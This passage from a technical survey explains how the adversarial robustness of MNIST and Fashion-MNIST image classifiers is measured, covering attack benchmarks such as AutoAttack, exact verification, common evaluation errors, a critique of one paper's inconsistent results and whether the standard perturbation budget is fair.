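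The contest was black-box at first: the organisers released the training code and architecture but kept the weights secret until October 2017. They published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file in advance so that anyone could later check that they hadn't swapped the network. The best black-box entry, which used a generative network called AdvGAN, reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. Examples made with PGD on three adversarially trained copies of the network reduced it to 93.54%, and those made on an undefended network reduced it to 96.81%.

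After releasing the weights, the organisers opened a white-box table. These are some of its entries:

| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | FGSM | 96.36% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

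Restarting PGD 50 times lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and nearly four years of new attacks lowered it by only another 1.6. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the network's worst-case accuracy at ε = 0.3 is not far below 88%. The table also scores each entry separately. An image that survives one attack may fail under another, so accuracy under all the entries combined could be lower than 88.00%.

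The organisers stopped accepting entries in May 2022. Because the contest used one network, it ranks attacks and can't show which defence works best.

### AutoAttack

To compare defences, an evaluator needs a test that works on many networks without adjustment. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack for this purpose. The user chooses only the norm and the budget, and the program runs four attacks:

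- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size, using cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss.
- APGD-DLR is the same method with a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB is a minimum-distance attack, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

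Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size wasn't halved at that check. After each halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far, so the later, smaller steps refine the best result of the wider early search.

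The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) addresses the problem that defeated early attacks on defensive distillation, where very large logits made the gradient vanish. Its basic form is

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose that the true class has a logit of 12 and the next two classes have 9 and 4. The loss is −3/8, or −0.375. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −300/800, which is the same number. Cross-entropy behaves differently. The true class's probability rises from about 0.95 to a value that the computer rounds to 1, and the gradient becomes zero.

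Croce and Hein tested nine defended MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. The table shows four of them, from papers by Zhang and colleagues (2020), Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Taghanaki and colleagues (2019).

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 98.38% | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% | 96.38% |
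| Mądry | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Atzmon | 99.35% | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% | 97.35% |
| Taghanaki | 98.86% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 64.25% |

For all nine networks, AutoAttack left accuracy about 1 to 64 points lower than the original paper had reported. The largest drop was for the Taghanaki network, and it carries a small caveat because Croce and Hein had to retrain that network themselves. On the Mądry network, AutoAttack came within half a point of the contest's best entry without any adjustment.

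Square Attack was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on every MNIST network, even though it uses less information than the other three attacks. One plausible reason is that robust MNIST networks learn brightness thresholds, which mask the gradients the other three rely on.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Its code page, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), recommends a separate version for classifiers that behave randomly, and since 2021 the program has warned users when the standard version may be unsuitable. A fixed set of attacks also can't cover every defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes how to design an attack for one particular defence, and defeats thirteen published defences whose own papers had already tried such attacks.

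### Does any ranking cover Fashion-MNIST?

RobustBench, the best-known successor to the AutoAttack tables, ranks models on the colour-image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues say that only their own leaderboard is still actively maintained. The AutoAttack code page still has the older MNIST table, but it has none for Fashion-MNIST. The top network in the MNIST table, from a 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues, has 96.34% accuracy at ε = 0.3.

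Even if RobustBench added these datasets, its rules would exclude some of the models that do well on them. It accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and don't run an optimisation to make a prediction. Boosted trees fail the first condition, and the analysis-by-synthesis model fails the last because it searches for the best reconstruction of each image.

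robust-ml takes another approach and lists published defences beside outside analyses of them. One MNIST entry is defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner overturned its original claim, so the list is useful only if readers also check the analyses.

Because of this gap, researchers working with Fashion-MNIST have to compare individual papers and run their own attacks. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel and Rauber name Foolbox, CleverHans and ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) as three major libraries for this. The libraries supply tested attack code, which avoids some programming errors, but they don't rank models. The user still chooses the attack, its budget and the number of steps, so two papers that both used ART may report attacks of very different strength.

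The most comparable Fashion-MNIST results so far, including the exact results for boosted trees and Durgule's PGD results for CNNs, use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Running AutoAttack on those CNNs at the same budget, using all 10,000 test images, would be a useful first step towards a shared table.

### Noise and blur are a different test

Corruption sets measure how well models classify images with ordinary damage. MNIST-C, for example, contains MNIST digits with fixed kinds of noise, blur and other distortions. These distortions are not tailored to the model under test, so a standard CNN can do well on them and still fail under PGD, which searches for the worst case.

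Good results against attacks don't guarantee good results on corrupted images. Croce and colleagues report that an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable example, since adversarial training did help on average across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, but it shows that accuracy on corrupted images can't replace robust accuracy.

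### Proof from below, attack from above

Exact verification determines whether any adversarial example exists within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues applied it to small MNIST networks in 2017 using mixed-integer programming, a method for finding the best solution when some variables can only be 0 or 1.

The difficulty in a ReLU network is that each unit can be on or off. Suppose that a unit's input x must lie between l and u for every permitted image, with l below 0 and u above 0. The solver describes its output y with a variable a, which is 0 or 1, and four conditions:

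- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal x, so the unit is on. If a = 0, the first and third force y to equal 0, so it is off. Every other operation in the network is a weighted sum, which the solver can handle directly. (Max-pooling needs similar extra variables.)

For each wrong class, the solver then looks for the permitted image that gives the true class the smallest lead. If the smallest lead is positive for all nine wrong classes, no attack can succeed. If any is negative, the solver has found an adversarial example. Unlike the interval bounds used in certified training, this calculation accounts for which outputs can occur together, so it doesn't reject safe images.

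The method requires so much computation that it is limited to small networks or networks trained for easy verification. A unit that stays on, or stays off, for every permitted image needs no extra variable, but 30 units that could go either way have about a billion combinations. Solvers can rule out many of these at once, though some images remain unsettled when time runs out. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition ranks verification programs by how many questions they settle, so its scores don't measure the networks' accuracy.

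When the solver can't settle every image, a proof still gives a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. The Zhang network in the AutoAttack table is proven to classify at least 93.32% of test images correctly under any perturbation within ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its worst-case accuracy is between these two figures, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 images undecided. The original paper reported 96.38%, which is at least 2.4 points too high.

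Proof matters most for defended networks. An undefended CNN seldom needs one, because attacks alone can bring its accuracy close to zero.

### Four common errors

An attack may take too few steps. If it starts from random noise, the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε. Zarras and colleagues' PGD attack fell well short of this. But an attack can meet this minimum and still be weak. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss often levelled off after a few steps, so 1,000 steps of a poorly chosen size could do less damage than a shorter run of Auto-PGD.

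Masked gradients can make a network look more robust than it is. APGD-CE lowered the Atzmon network's accuracy by a quarter of a point, but the full AutoAttack lowered it by 8.5 points. Croce and Hein found that the gradient of the CIFAR-10 network from the same paper was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predictions, made PGD far more effective.

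Several results should make a reader suspect masking:

- An attack without gradients does more damage than PGD.
- FGSM does more damage than PGD with enough steps.
- Accuracy stays well above 10% at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every MNIST image the same grey.
- Dividing the logits by a constant changes the accuracy under attack.

A network can pass all four checks and still have misleading gradients, so they don't replace a varied set of attacks.

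Readers can't interpret ε without knowing the pixel scale. If an experimenter divides the pixels by their standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST, and then applies ε = 0.3, the real budget is 0.3 × 0.31, or about 0.09. Hummel and colleagues' undefended CNN still classified about 75% of images correctly under PGD at 0.1, so a mistake in scale can make such a network look well defended. If the pixels run from 0 to 255, a budget of 0.3 is less than one grey level and has almost no effect. AutoAttack takes pixel values between 0 and 1, so any rescaling belongs inside the model.

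Accuracy estimates are less precise when they come from small samples. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of an estimate from n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin of error in the last column is about twice the standard error.

| Test images | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | ±10 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3 points |
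| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1 point |

The *RobustBench* tutorial attacks a robust CIFAR-10 network on 50 images and finds 58% accuracy under PGD from Foolbox, then 52% under a shortened AutoAttack. The network's accuracy on the full test set under the complete AutoAttack is 59.53%. The shortened attack is weaker, so the lower accuracy on 50 images must be due to the choice of images. With 50 images, the standard error is about 7 points.

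Random sampling can make measured robustness too high or too low, but a weak attack can only make a model look more robust than it is. Testing more images with the same weak attack reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the overestimate caused by the attack.

### How can one attack leave 97.7% and another 1.35%?

Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, used ART to run six attacks on MNIST. Despite the title, the MNIST model they describe has no convolutional layers, only a dense layer of 128 units between the 784 input pixels and the ten outputs. They give a budget for FGSM (ε = 0.1) but not for the other attacks, and they don't report clean accuracy.

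They do report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how much the images changed. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change per pixel is 10^(−PSNR/20). The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Attack | Accuracy | PSNR | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10% | 22.5 | 0.075 |
| Basic iterative method | 2% | 22.55 | 0.075 |
| JSMA | 7.5% | 23.56 | 0.066 |
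| PGD | 1.35% | 13.52 | 0.211 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.7% | 13.41 | 0.214 |
| DeepFool | 0.98% | 2.62 | 0.740 |

The FGSM result fits the stated budget. About 81% of MNIST pixels are black, and clipping cancels the change to roughly half of them. About 60% of all pixels therefore change by 0.1, giving a root-mean-square change of 0.077.

PGD and the basic iterative method differ only in the random start, yet PGD changed the images nearly three times as much. Its budget must have been larger, probably close to 0.3, so the comparison between the two methods is unfair.

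The result for Carlini and Wagner's attack is the strangest. The attack is designed to find small changes, but the reported change corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 6, more than four times what Carlini and Wagner needed on a standard CNN. Even so, the network classified 97.7% of the images correctly. Its average loss was 0.074, as one would expect on clean digits.

The accuracy was most likely measured on unaltered images. If the search ran for too few steps, or gave too little weight to causing an error, it may have found no adversarial examples and returned the originals. A bug that evaluated the clean test set would have the same effect. The PSNR must then come from other images, because unaltered images would show no change. All four image-quality measures for this attack are almost identical to those for PGD, which suggests that they were calculated from the PGD images.

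DeepFool also searches for small changes, but a root-mean-square change of 0.74 destroys most of a digit. Podder and Ghosh conclude that DeepFool is the most effective of the six attacks, but their results don't support this, since almost any attack would succeed with changes that large.

Other inconsistencies add to the doubt. According to the text, the model was trained with the Adam optimiser, but the FGSM loss of 3.08 matches a later test with Adadelta, in which the loss with Adam was 8.6. The results for varying the number of neurons are identical to those for varying the number of classes, and one accuracy is listed as an impossible 1.24. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under FGSM was 19%, but the PSNR of 4.28 implies a change of 0.61 per pixel, which is more than a budget of 0.1 allows.

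These figures are therefore poor evidence of which attack is strongest or how robust the model is. Reporting the clean accuracy, each attack's settings and the share of images on which it succeeded would have exposed most of the problems.

### Can the course of an attack reveal robustness?

Durgule tested whether measurements taken during a PGD attack can distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. For each of the three Fashion-MNIST networks, the experiment ran 20 attack steps at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images and recorded the loss after every step.

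The loss rose quickly in the undefended network but slowly and smoothly in the two adversarially trained ones, whose average final losses were close, at 0.388 and 0.440. Yet the two adversarially trained networks' accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concludes that a smooth loss curve doesn't measure robustness.

The conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but the comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks' accuracies differ by only about two points, so similar losses are expected. To show that loss curves hide a large difference in robustness, Durgule would have to compare them at ε = 0.2, where that difference appears.

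Durgule found that the step at which each image first fails separates the networks more clearly, but this measure has the same limitation. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy shows that about 85% of correctly classified images survive in one network and 89% in the other. Because most of these images never fail at this budget, a large difference in failure times could involve only a minority of them. Failure times can show how quickly an attack works, but robust accuracy at several budgets compares the networks more directly.

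### Is ε = 0.3 still a fair budget?

All these tests assume that the attacker's changes leave the true label intact. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, that assumption is doubtful. An attacker can fade an existing white stroke and draw a faint new one on the black background:

| ε | Faded stroke | New stroke | Ratio of brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
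| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At ε = 0.1, an added stroke is barely visible beside the original ones. At 0.3 it is almost half as bright as they are, and two such strokes in the right places could turn a 3 into a faint 8. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed people digits altered in this way, and people saw some of them as different digits.

This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that digits of different classes are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm, because they compared real digits, most of which have bright strokes. A faint 8 can lie within 0.3 of a 3 without resembling any image in the dataset.

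If an attack changes a 3 so much that people see an 8, robust accuracy still counts 3 as the correct answer. A proof of robustness makes the problem worse, because it guarantees the same answer for every permitted change, including those that turn the image into another digit. A network certified at a large perturbation budget may be ignoring strokes that people use to read the digit.

A budget of 0.3 is still useful for comparing a new MNIST result with older ones, since most published defences use it. It is less useful for measuring resistance to changes that people would consider harmless. Smaller budgets are enough to show that an undefended CNN is vulnerable, and reporting accuracy across a range of budgets would avoid relying on one disputed value.

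The usual Fashion-MNIST budget of 0.1 raises the same question on a smaller scale. An attacker can erase a contrast of up to 0.2 between neighbouring areas by brightening the darker one by 0.1 and darkening the lighter one by 0.1. If only a faint line of buttons distinguishes a coat from a pullover, this could remove the evidence for the true label. Asking people to classify the altered images would show how often this happens.
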